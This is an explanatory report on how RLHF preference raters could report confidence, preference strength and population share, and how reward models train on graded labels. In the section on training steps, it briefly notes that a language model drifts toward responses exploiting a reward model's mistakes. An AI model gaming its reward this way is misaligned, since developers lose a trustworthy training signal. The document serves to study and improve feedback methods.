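# Eliciting graded confidence and honest reports from preference raters

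## What do preference raters report now, and what else could they be asked?

Preference raters are people paid to judge the outputs of AI systems. Most work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. A model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce harmful or useless patterns from its training data along with the good ones, so developers train it further on human judgements of its answers. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the basic form of RLHF, a rater (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler") reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The recorded pick is called a preference label.

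### From a label to a trained system

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the process into four steps. Raters compare responses. If several raters saw the same pair, the developer combines their labels, for instance by majority vote. The developer then fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, explains that developers penalize the language model for drifting far from its starting point during this last step, because otherwise it finds responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same labels.

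Raters choose and do not score, so something has to turn choices into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula turns this gap of 1 into a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from raters' preferences. If three quarters of raters prefer A, the gap must be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Training a reward model amounts to doing this calculation for many thousands of pairs at once, looking for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

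Many raters already choose from more than two options. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so raters must favor one response. Both are Likert scales, ordered sets of options borrowed from survey research. Raters in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose A, B, a tie, or a fourth option for pairs in which both responses were bad or that nobody could judge reliably.

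Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces the ranking to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, although training losses that accept graded labels exist. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose raters marked the preferred response as significantly, plainly, slightly or marginally better. The developers then merged the top two levels and discarded the other labels.

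### Three identical labels

Suppose three raters compare two responses to a prompt asking for a short history of the Suez Canal. Response A correctly gives the opening year as 1869, and response B gives it as 1896. All three raters pick A. One has checked A's facts and is 95% sure that B contains an error. Another did not notice the dates and thinks A reads slightly better. The last has no view and guesses. The dataset records only that each rater preferred A, so the fact-checker's row is identical to the guesser's, and ordinary Bradley-Terry training gives all three rows equal weight.

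Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help much. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* They consider anonymous forced choices, where the developer cannot link labels to raters and a rater without a preference has to pick anyway, as if by tossing a coin. Such labels show the net lean towards one response but not its source. For example, a 70:30 split in favour of A could come from a population in which 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or from one in which 40% firmly prefer A and the other 60% see no difference and divide evenly.

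Asking each rater to judge the pair twice distinguishes the two populations, because nobody in the first contradicts themselves, while about 30% of the repeated judgements in the second disagree. Repetition cannot distinguish a rater who sees no difference from one who has a leaning but reports it erratically. That requires giving raters an option to abstain. The proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first once the rater's underlying view is fixed, so a rater who simply remembers the first answer would violate this assumption. The paper's experiments use only simulated data.

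Two studies offer some evidence of how often real raters guess. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe labels as ranging from answers with no opinion behind them, which survey researchers have documented since the 1960s, through preferences that people build on the spot from whatever catches their attention, to settled preferences. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences, so the figure is more relevant to contested questions than to factual ones such as canal dates. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small direct test in which ten participants labelled pairs on a five-point scale, then judged the same pairs again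 after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

### Confidence, strength and population share

A richer report could carry at least three different numbers. *Confidence* is the probability a rater gives to their own judgement being correct. *Preference strength* is how much better the rater thinks one response is, however sure they are. *Population share* is the proportion of people who would choose A. Invented figures for the Suez raters show how far these can come apart:

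| Rater | Confidence that A is the correct pick | Preference strength | Expected share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker | 95% | Large | 40% |
| Finds A slightly better to read | 70% | Small | 60% |
| Guesser | 50% | None | 50% |

The fact-checker expects only 40% of people to choose A, because B is livelier and few readers know the date. This is consistent with her being nearly certain that A is the right choice.

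Looking up the year shows whether the rater was right, but one lookup cannot refute a stated confidence of 95%, since she should be wrong one time in twenty at that level. If she gives that figure on a hundred pairs, about 95 of those judgements should be right. This agreement between stated probabilities and results is called calibration. It requires a standard of correctness, which exists for a date but may not exist for a judgement that one response "reads slightly better".

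Population share has a standard of its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define it as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a given response, and estimate it by averaging several votes. The estimate is noisy when votes are few. If the true share is 80%, ten independent votes leave a typical error of about 13 percentage points, and a hundred votes leave about 4. The developer also has to decide whose share it is, since a pool of engineers and a pool of schoolteachers may split differently. (The votes in Li and colleagues' own experiments came from a language model playing assorted personas, so their results bear on the method and not on what people prefer.)

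Preference strength cannot be checked this way. No reference work lists how much better one history of the Suez Canal is than another, and counting votes does not measure the difference either. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two improvements: correcting an obvious spelling error, and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Both win close to 100% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model infers preference strength from the share of people who prefer a response, so it assigns the two improvements similar gaps, even though the second matters far more.

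The failure matters when a developer has to choose between whole models. If one model fixes the medical error and another wins two prompts on spelling and style, a count of wins favours the stylish model by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response won can always find the model its developer would most prefer. They propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better response, because dollar amounts can be compared as ratios and Likert ratings cannot. Their raters only stated amounts and did not pay them. A developer can test such answers indirectly, by asking again later or by checking whether they predict other choices, but a rater who consistently exaggerates could pass both tests.

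Wording can change which of these quantities a rater reports. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would think the response better. This makes the label checkable, but it also means that raters forecast a population share when the label sounds like a report of strength. A trivial spelling fix that everyone prefers would then earn the top grade. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) separates two of the quantities by treating a rater's low confidence as measurement noise and disagreement between confident raters as a feature of the item.

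### What an honest report is a report of

A rater cannot report honestly without knowing what the question is about, and Coyne argues that developers rarely make this clear. He distinguishes three roles a rater might have.

Under *extension*, the rater applies the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened raters partly on whether the raters agreed with them. An honest label here is the rater's best forecast of what the developer would choose, even if the rater would choose differently.

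Under *evidence*, the rater reports on something the developer does not decide. It may be a fact, such as the year the canal opened, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. The fact-checker's honest answer is A if the question is about accuracy and B if it is about what most readers would choose.

Under *authority*, raters help decide how the system should behave because of whom they represent, somewhat as a jury or a small legislature does. Coyne concedes that a lone rater has no such standing. That would require a random or representative group and a developer willing to be bound by the result. An honest label is then the rater's own considered choice, with no answer key to match.

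Which checks make sense depends on the rater's role. A gold question, a task with a trusted answer hidden among ordinary tasks, suits raters who extend the developer's judgement. It can also work when the trusted answer is an established fact. Gold questions are counterproductive if the developer wants to learn how a population divides, because they penalize raters for holding the minority view. Coyne recommends splitting the work by subject, with evidence used to judge factual accuracy, the developer mostly deciding tone, and a representative group deciding whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Raters told only to prefer the more "helpful" response must each choose their own role. Coyne suspects that this partly explains the low agreement between raters, but he has no experiment to show it.

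### Pay, and the firm in the middle

A payment rule is *incentive compatible* when an honest report earns the rater the most on average, given how likely she thinks each outcome is. Suppose the fact-checker receives a bonus of 10 cents whenever her label matches that of another rater drawn at random, and she expects 40% of raters to pick A. Reporting A, her honest choice, earns her 4 cents on average and reporting B earns her 6, so the bonus rewards her for hiding the error she found. If she had been asked which response most people would choose, B would have been her honest answer, and the same bonus would have rewarded honesty. A payment rule can therefore be incentive compatible for one question but not for another.

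A flat fee per task pays a rater the same whether she picks A, picks B or tosses a coin, so it gives her no reason to lie, but also no reason to read carefully. Some scoring formulas pay the most for an honest probability, but they only address how she reports a belief she already has. They don't settle whether the bonus is large enough to make her look up the date. Rawat lists inattention, strategy and ideology among the things that can shape a label before any reward model is trained on it.

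Developers commonly buy preference data from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters. According to Lambert, the two firms sign a contract and agree on detailed instructions, which outsiders normally never see, and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, with much of the early data discarded while the two sides work out what they want. A developer that wants honest labels can therefore write a question about confidence into the instructions while the vendor pays raters for something else, such as speed.

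### A label, a critique and a final label

Even honest raters can make errors they don't notice. A two-step protocol is meant to catch these errors. The rater records a first label, reads a critique (an argument against that label or one of the responses), and then records a final label. Any change between the two labels is called a revision. A person or an AI system can write the critique, which may be sound or misleading.

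Suppose the three Suez raters read a critique that favours B because B explains how the builders raised their money and A does not. The rater who found A slightly better to read might reasonably switch. The guesser, who had no reason for choosing A, might switch too. The fact-checker has good reason to stay with A, because the critique doesn't address the wrong date. With binary labels, a rater whose confidence in A falls from 55% to 45% appears to have reversed completely, while one whose confidence falls from 95% to 60% appears not to have changed. Asking for a probability before and after the critique would capture the size of each shift.

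Raters may also know their own first label less well than the two-step protocol requires. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment in which annotators failed to detect that their preferences had been swapped, so a rater who defends a label against a critique may be defending a choice she never made. Among other remedies, the paper recommends that raters state their criteria before they commit to an answer. If raters in the two-step protocol wrote a reason beside their first label, the developer could see whether the critique addressed it. Pay would still influence them, because a rater who isn't paid for the time it takes to reopen the task has a reason to keep A however good the argument for B is.

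## Can raters put a reliable number on their preference?

Leaving aside how raters are paid, a graded label is worth collecting only if the rater would give roughly the same grade again and the developer knows what the grade refers to. Raters are fairly consistent when the exact number doesn't have to match. Knowing what a grade refers to is harder, because in most formats the same answer can reflect several different states of mind.

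### What the numbers mean

A rater who marks A "slightly better" on a Likert scale may be sure that A is a little better, or may think A is much better but be unsure. The midpoint is even more ambiguous. For the two Suez responses, it could come from a rater who finds them equally good, one who can't tell whether 1869 or 1896 is right, or one who clicked the middle button without reading.

Some scales use the same rating for low confidence and for a tie. Raters in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) chose which of two stories was more like a reference story and gave their confidence from 1 to 5, where 1 also meant that the two were equally similar. A rater who was certain of a tie therefore had to report the lowest confidence, and no rater ever chose 1.

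Adding levels to a scale doesn't help if raters can't tell them apart. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), participants found five levels more confusing for style than for content, so the researchers cut the style scale to three. They also stopped asking which of two replies was more reasonable, because raters tended to think a reply either made sense or didn't, and struggled to rank two that did.

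A tie button lets raters distinguish "equal" from "slightly better", but some raters use it far more than others. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting score 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, compare them in pairs. One specialist declared no ties, and another declared them in 25.7% of comparisons. Specialists who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking, which suggests that some of their ties hid real differences.

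A slider from 0 to 100 can record either a grade for one response or the strength of a preference between two. If raters grade responses one at a time, the developer has to subtract one grade from another to get preference strength. If the slider runs from A to B, raters report strength directly by how far they move it from the middle. Both scales have limits. For example, a rater who has already given one response 100 can't give a better one a higher grade.

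Stated probabilities have the clearest definition, and a developer with trusted answers can check their calibration. But 50% can mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the rater has no idea. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites research that people give poorly calibrated numerical estimates, so it offers its 480 raters an "unsure" button instead. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), however, concludes from the literature that annotators' confidence scores are usually reliable, although unskilled annotators overestimate themselves.

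Rough confidence levels carry information. In *PADMÉ* (2026), three raters judged each of 150 pairs and marked each judgement as a guess, a leaning or certain. On the 41 pairs where all three were certain, their agreement was 0.545 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On the other 109 pairs it was 0.270. This is evidence that raters agree more when they are all certain, but it doesn't establish that they are calibrated, because three certain raters can share a mistake. The scale also assigns no probability to "leaning", so nobody can check whether leanings are right as often as they should be.

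Willingness to pay, the dollar measure of preference strength, also depends on how much money the rater has. A rater on a tight budget may offer $1 for an improvement, while a wealthier rater who cares about it no more offers $5. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each rater's amounts by the spread of that rater's answers.

Response time is the only one of these signals that raters don't report themselves. A fast choice may indicate a strong preference, because large differences are easier to spot, and some training methods rely on this. But a fast choice may also come from a rater who did not read the options. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to flag unusually fast choices for review, so a two-second click could count as a strong preference in one project and as suspected carelessness in another. Response time also depends on how fast the rater reads. Judgements in *Modeling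 Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading a caption, and two long chatbot answers would take far longer to read.

### One scale, many users

Zhao and colleagues' specialists could look at reference paintings for each score level at any time, but they still used the scale very differently. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one specialist to 81% for another, and average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

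A small invented example shows the damage this can do. Two raters score four histories of the Suez Canal from 0 to 100:

| Response | Generous rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 60 |
| C | 85 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 20 |

Both raters rank the responses in the same order. But suppose the generous rater had scored only D and the strict rater only B. The dataset would then contain 80 for D and 60 for B, and a reward model trained on it would learn that D is better, which neither rater believes.

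The usual fix is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The generous rater's average is 87.5 and their standard deviation is 5.6. The strict rater's average is 50 and their standard deviation is 22.4. After rescaling, both raters' scores are 1.34 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D.

This assumes that the two raters differ only in how they use the scale. But the generous rater may really think the four histories are about equally good, while the strict rater thinks D is terrible. Rescaling would still produce the same result, erasing a real difference in preference strength. The developer can't tell from the eight numbers which explanation is right, and dividing dollar amounts by each rater's spread carries the same risk.

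Rescaling also fails when raters see different material. If the generous rater scores only A and B, and the strict rater scores only C and D, each has one response above their own average and one below it. Rescaling then gives C the same score as A.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, reduces this last problem by giving all raters a common reference. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences first scores each response. Raj then fits a straight line for each rater:

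rating = slope × reward model score + offset

The offset describes how generous the rater is, and the slope describes how widely they spread their ratings. A line through a handful of points is unreliable, so Raj pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling error of that rater's estimate, which shrinks as ratings accumulate.

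Raj's main test uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. The estimates imply that these raters' offsets typically differ from the average by about 11 points. They also imply that a rater's own offset gets about half the weight after five ratings and about 91% after fifty.

Across 1,394 PRISM raters, the correction cut the typical error in predicting unseen ratings from 25.5 points out of 100 to 23.3, a fall of 8.58%. The fall was 5.88% in the strictest test, where Raj held back whole conversations. Adjusting only each rater's offset cut the error by 7.46%, so most of the benefit comes from accounting for how generously each rater scores. Raters do use the scale differently, but most of the error has other sources, such as individual taste, inconsistency and the reward model's own mistakes.

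With about three ratings per rater, the correction does worse than using a single line for everyone, and it starts to do better at five. It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It also pulls people with few ratings towards the majority, so Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter.

A correction that follows a rising straight line also cannot change the order of a rater's responses. The reward model picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the correction. Raj's method also barely improved results on MultiPref, a dataset of five-point preference labels. Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

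### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Per-rater correction can't help when someone gives the same response a different score each time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters judged the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same rater had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of 683 PRISM pairs and 35.7% of 673 PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

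The PRISM count includes pairs that a careful rater might well score differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had the same prompt and the same response, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. Among those 44, one rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100, and another gave an accurate answer about burying a geocache both 89 and 15. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so they show how large the swings can be but provide little evidence of how common such swings are.

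PluriHarms gives a better idea of how often rewording a request changes its rating. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it. The rate varied widely by topic, with 24.2% for the reactor pair and 5.0% for a pair about Goldman Sachs.

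For the filtering analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They took the variance of each rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided it by the variance expected if that rater's scores were grouped at random. A low ratio means the rater scores prompts on that theme similarly. But prompts on one theme can differ in severity, so a rater who makes fine distinctions may also have a high ratio.

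The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If both halves rated about as many prompts, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points, though the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the effect of filtering.

The headline figure of 18.6% of majority verdicts reversed may combine two separate comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. If so, filtering out inconsistent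 raters reverses about one verdict in nine, not one in five.

That is still a lot for a safety dataset, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not fix it, because the less consistent raters were also more lenient. (Part of this link may be arithmetic, since scores close to 100 have little room to vary.) A steady average can still be biased. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers and repeatedly split the data into random halves. The overall preferences in each half were almost the same, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1, but this test can't reveal a bias that both halves share.

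Developers also can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance, because age, education, income and politics predicted almost none of it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained reward model.

### Are numbers noisier and more tiring than choices?

The traditional argument against asking raters for numbers is that people are bad at giving them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes numerical feedback as more expressive than a plain choice, but also as something that can be poorly calibrated, varies more between annotators and depends on the order of examples. Other researchers have worried about the mental effort of giving numbers.

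Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested the objection directly. They showed 90 online workers 200 short clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the workers answered "good" or "bad" and half gave a score from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred, which the workers did not know. The last column below gives the agreement that answers spread randomly and evenly over the options would produce:

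| Format | Agreement with own earlier answer | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

Even with two points of slack, random scores would pass the test less often than random button presses would match. A score out of ten therefore seems to be reliable to within about two points. The objection is stronger on drift and differences between people. The pattern of answers changed significantly between the two halves for 27 of the 45 workers who gave scores, compared with 15 of the 45 who pressed buttons. Workers who gave scores also differed more from each other.

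Preference labels on chatbot answers have had less testing. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters chose the same side again for 73.9% of the 46 pairs they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 marked "slightly better". If that gap is real, developers can use the grade to predict which labels are likely to last. With so few pairs and raters, however, the gap could easily be chance. The researchers considered the weaker labels unreliable enough to exclude when testing their reward model.

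Raters can be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, and their ratings were stable when they saw the pairs again in reverse order. Yet agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form.

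The limited evidence mostly suggests that giving a number adds little effort. Yu and colleagues' two groups took almost the same time, 29 minutes 22 seconds with buttons and 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores, but half an hour of rating clips is too short to show much about fatigue at the end of a working day. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers estimated that adding a dollar amount took them roughly 6–10% longer, but this was not timed. Users in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found a slider between two options slightly harder than a plain choice, but the robot they were teaching learned considerably more from it.

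Plain comparisons can also take a lot of time. Zhao and colleagues' specialists agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they scored them, at 0.795 against 0.697 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. But the comparisons took about 108 hours and the scores about 7, because each specialist had to judge 612 pairs to rank 50 paintings. When the researchers converted the scores into verdicts on the same pairs, the direct comparisons still showed more agreement, so the extra hours don't explain the whole advantage. They used both methods, taking the order from the comparisons and setting the scale with paintings whose scores the specialists agreed on.

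## How are reward models trained on graded labels, and do they improve?

Even a grade that is reliable only to within a notch or two could improve a reward model, provided the training formula uses it. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the scores fit the labels badly. If d is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for one label is

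loss = −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This loss keeps falling as d grows, so training on any label pushes the two scores further apart, though more weakly as the gap widens. The labels "slightly better" and "significantly better" have the same effect.

### Where the grade enters the formula

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare three common ways of adding the grade. One is to turn it into a probability p, known as a soft label:

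loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, so training widens the gap between the scores only until it reaches log(p / (1 − p)). If the gap is larger than that, training narrows it.

Another is to subtract a margin m inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

A pair with a margin of 3 and a score gap of 3 has the same loss as a pair with no margin and tied scores, so training continues to widen the gap strongly until it is well past the margin.

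Developers can also multiply the whole loss by a weight w:

loss = −w log σ(d)

A weight of 3 has the same effect as putting the pair in the dataset three times, and a weight of zero removes it. Papers use the terms "margin" and "weight" inconsistently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses values of 10, 3 and 1 for three sizes of difference and calls them margins, but they multiply the loss, so they act as weights.

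If raters state a value v, such as a sum of money, the developer can train the reward model with squared error, (d − v)², which is lowest when the reward gap d equals v.

The table shows how strongly one label pushes on a pair whose gap is currently 1, measured by how fast the loss falls as the gap grows. The settings in brackets are for a top grade and for "slightly better":

| Loss | Push, top grade | Push, "slightly better" | Gap at which the push stops |
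|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | Never |
| Margin (3 or 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 | Never |
| Weight (3 or 1) | 0.81 | 0.27 | Never |
| Soft label (0.95 or 0.75) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 2.94 or 1.10 |
| Squared error (value 3 or 1) | 4.00 | 0 | 3 or 1 |

Margins and weights make strong preferences count for more than they would in ordinary training, while soft labels make every preference count for less, with the largest reduction for weak ones. Two developers who both train on graded labels may therefore be changing their reward models in opposite directions.

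Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick the margins, weights and probabilities by hand. They instead use the data to estimate cut-offs that divide the score gap into grades. With cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a gap of 1 would mean a 24% chance that the rater marks the response "slightly better", 26% for "better" and 12% for "much better". Training adjusts the scores and cut-offs together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible.

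### When a sure rater sees a trivial difference

Suppose a rater is 95% sure that correcting a spelling error improves one response, and 60% sure that one of two medical answers is safer. If the developer uses these confidences as soft labels, they imply a score gap of 2.94 for the spelling correction and 0.41 for the medical answer, a sevenfold difference. A language model trained on the resulting scores would be rewarded more for good spelling than for safe advice.

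The formula works as intended if p is a population share and the developer only wants to predict what people choose. It goes wrong when p is one rater's confidence, or when the developer treats the gap as a measure of importance. In the Suez example, the fact-checker's 95% confidence in A implies a gap of 2.94 in A's favour, but her forecast that 40% of people will choose A implies a gap of 0.41 in B's favour. Both reports are honest, so whether she pushes the scores towards A or B depends on which question the developer asked.

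### Finer grades as less noisy votes

Liu and colleagues provide a theory of why soft labels should help. They give each level a number, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better", and assume that for any pair of responses, raters' numbers average out to the share of the population that prefers the first response. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd.

Suppose 80% of the population prefers A. If labels have two levels, 80% of them are 1 and 20% are 0. If labels have three levels, 60% could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5, which also averages 0.8. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its average depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, both sets of labels would therefore produce the same reward model.

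With limited data, the three-level labels are better because they vary less around 0.8, with a variance of 0.06 compared with 0.16 for the two-level labels. Tossing a coin for every tie would turn the three-level labels into the two-level ones, since half of the 40% that are ties would go to A. The two-level labels are therefore three-level labels with added noise unrelated to the responses.

Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind never increase Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter limit on how much worse a reward model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs.

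This argument implies that finer grades should help less as the dataset grows. It also depends on the grades being unbiased. If raters tend to avoid the top level, or report their own confidence when the developer wants the share of people who would prefer a response, adding levels can move the average away from the truth, and more data won't correct this bias.

The paper's experiments do not test whether human grades meet the assumption. A large reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers rounded it randomly to the available levels in a way that kept the average right. They then trained two small reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better response:

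| Labels | Llama (1 billion parameters) | Gemma (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, reward models trained on five-level labels beat those trained on two-level labels by less than half a percentage point.

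A second experiment held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy on RewardBench was unchanged for Llama and rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma. When half were ties, accuracy fell slightly for both. Ties can therefore be about as useful as decided pairs, so discarding them loses useful data. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

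### What large developers did with their grades

Meta used margins in 2023. Its raters marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). *Llama 2* (2023) reports tests of two sets of margins, one of which assigned 3, 2, 1 and 0 to these grades. Margins made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and larger margins helped more. But they also pushed scores towards two extremes, which could give the language model less guidance on how to turn a good answer into a very good one.

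A year later Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the team saw diminishing improvements as it scaled up the data. Liu and colleagues' theory would predict this if grades mainly reduce noise. Removing the margin merged the top two levels. The team also filtered out pairs with similar responses. Besides choosing between responses, raters sometimes edited the winner to improve it, which gave the reward model three ranked responses instead of two.

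Other tests found that margins have to reflect how strong each preference actually is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested margins on synthetic data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. Ordinary DPO scored 71.6 on RewardBench. Giving every pair a margin of 1 resulted in a score of 71.4, while setting each margin to the pair's true difference raised the score to 73.7. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which calculated preference strength instead of asking raters for it, found that margins helped across the whole dataset but added little on the strongest 10% of preferences, where the score gaps were already large.

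NVIDIA has gone furthest in publishing graded human labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added comparisons to a dataset of individual ratings to test both kinds of training on matched data. Reward models trained on ratings and those trained on comparisons performed about equally well. Among the comparison losses, the one that weighted each comparison by preference strength worked best.

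Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered and averaged the grades in NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, before training reward models on them. They collected three to five labels for each pair on a six-level scale with no tie option. They kept the three labels that agreed most, discarded pairs on which those three differed by more than two points, and rounded the average to a whole number. Pairs that averaged zero stayed in the published dataset, but the team left them out of reward model training. Liu and colleagues' method would keep these pairs in training with a soft label of 0.5.

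The published grades also differed by vendor. Labels from Scale AI, which handled general, science and coding prompts, clustered around "better" in either direction, while those from Translated, which handled other languages, clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. If rater training explains the gap, a loss weighted by grade would give Scale AI's pairs more influence because its raters use the scale differently, a problem that also arises between individual raters.

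### No formula wins consistently

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on each of NVIDIA's two datasets and compared the losses. These are the average RewardBench scores, with the symmetric version of their own method in the last column:

| Dataset and base model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Learned cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
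| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned cut-offs performed best in three of the six settings, weights in two and soft labels in one, so a developer who tested only one base model could easily choose the wrong loss. Wang and colleagues consider the benchmark unsuitable for strong reward models, because the best already score above 95% and some of its pairs contain formatting clues to the right answer.

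These scores also can't show whether collecting grades was worthwhile, because the comparison doesn't include ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method with it in only one setting, Llama on HelpSteer2, where learned cut-offs reduced errors from 433 to 282. They emphasize that the average size of the wrong gap fell much further, by 87%. Part of that fall may be an artefact, since their method penalizes large cut-offs, which tends to keep all the scores small.

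When the researchers moved every label by one level, the learned cut-offs moved too, so performance barely changed. But the model uses one set of cut-offs for all raters, so it can't correct for the difference between a generous rater and a strict one.

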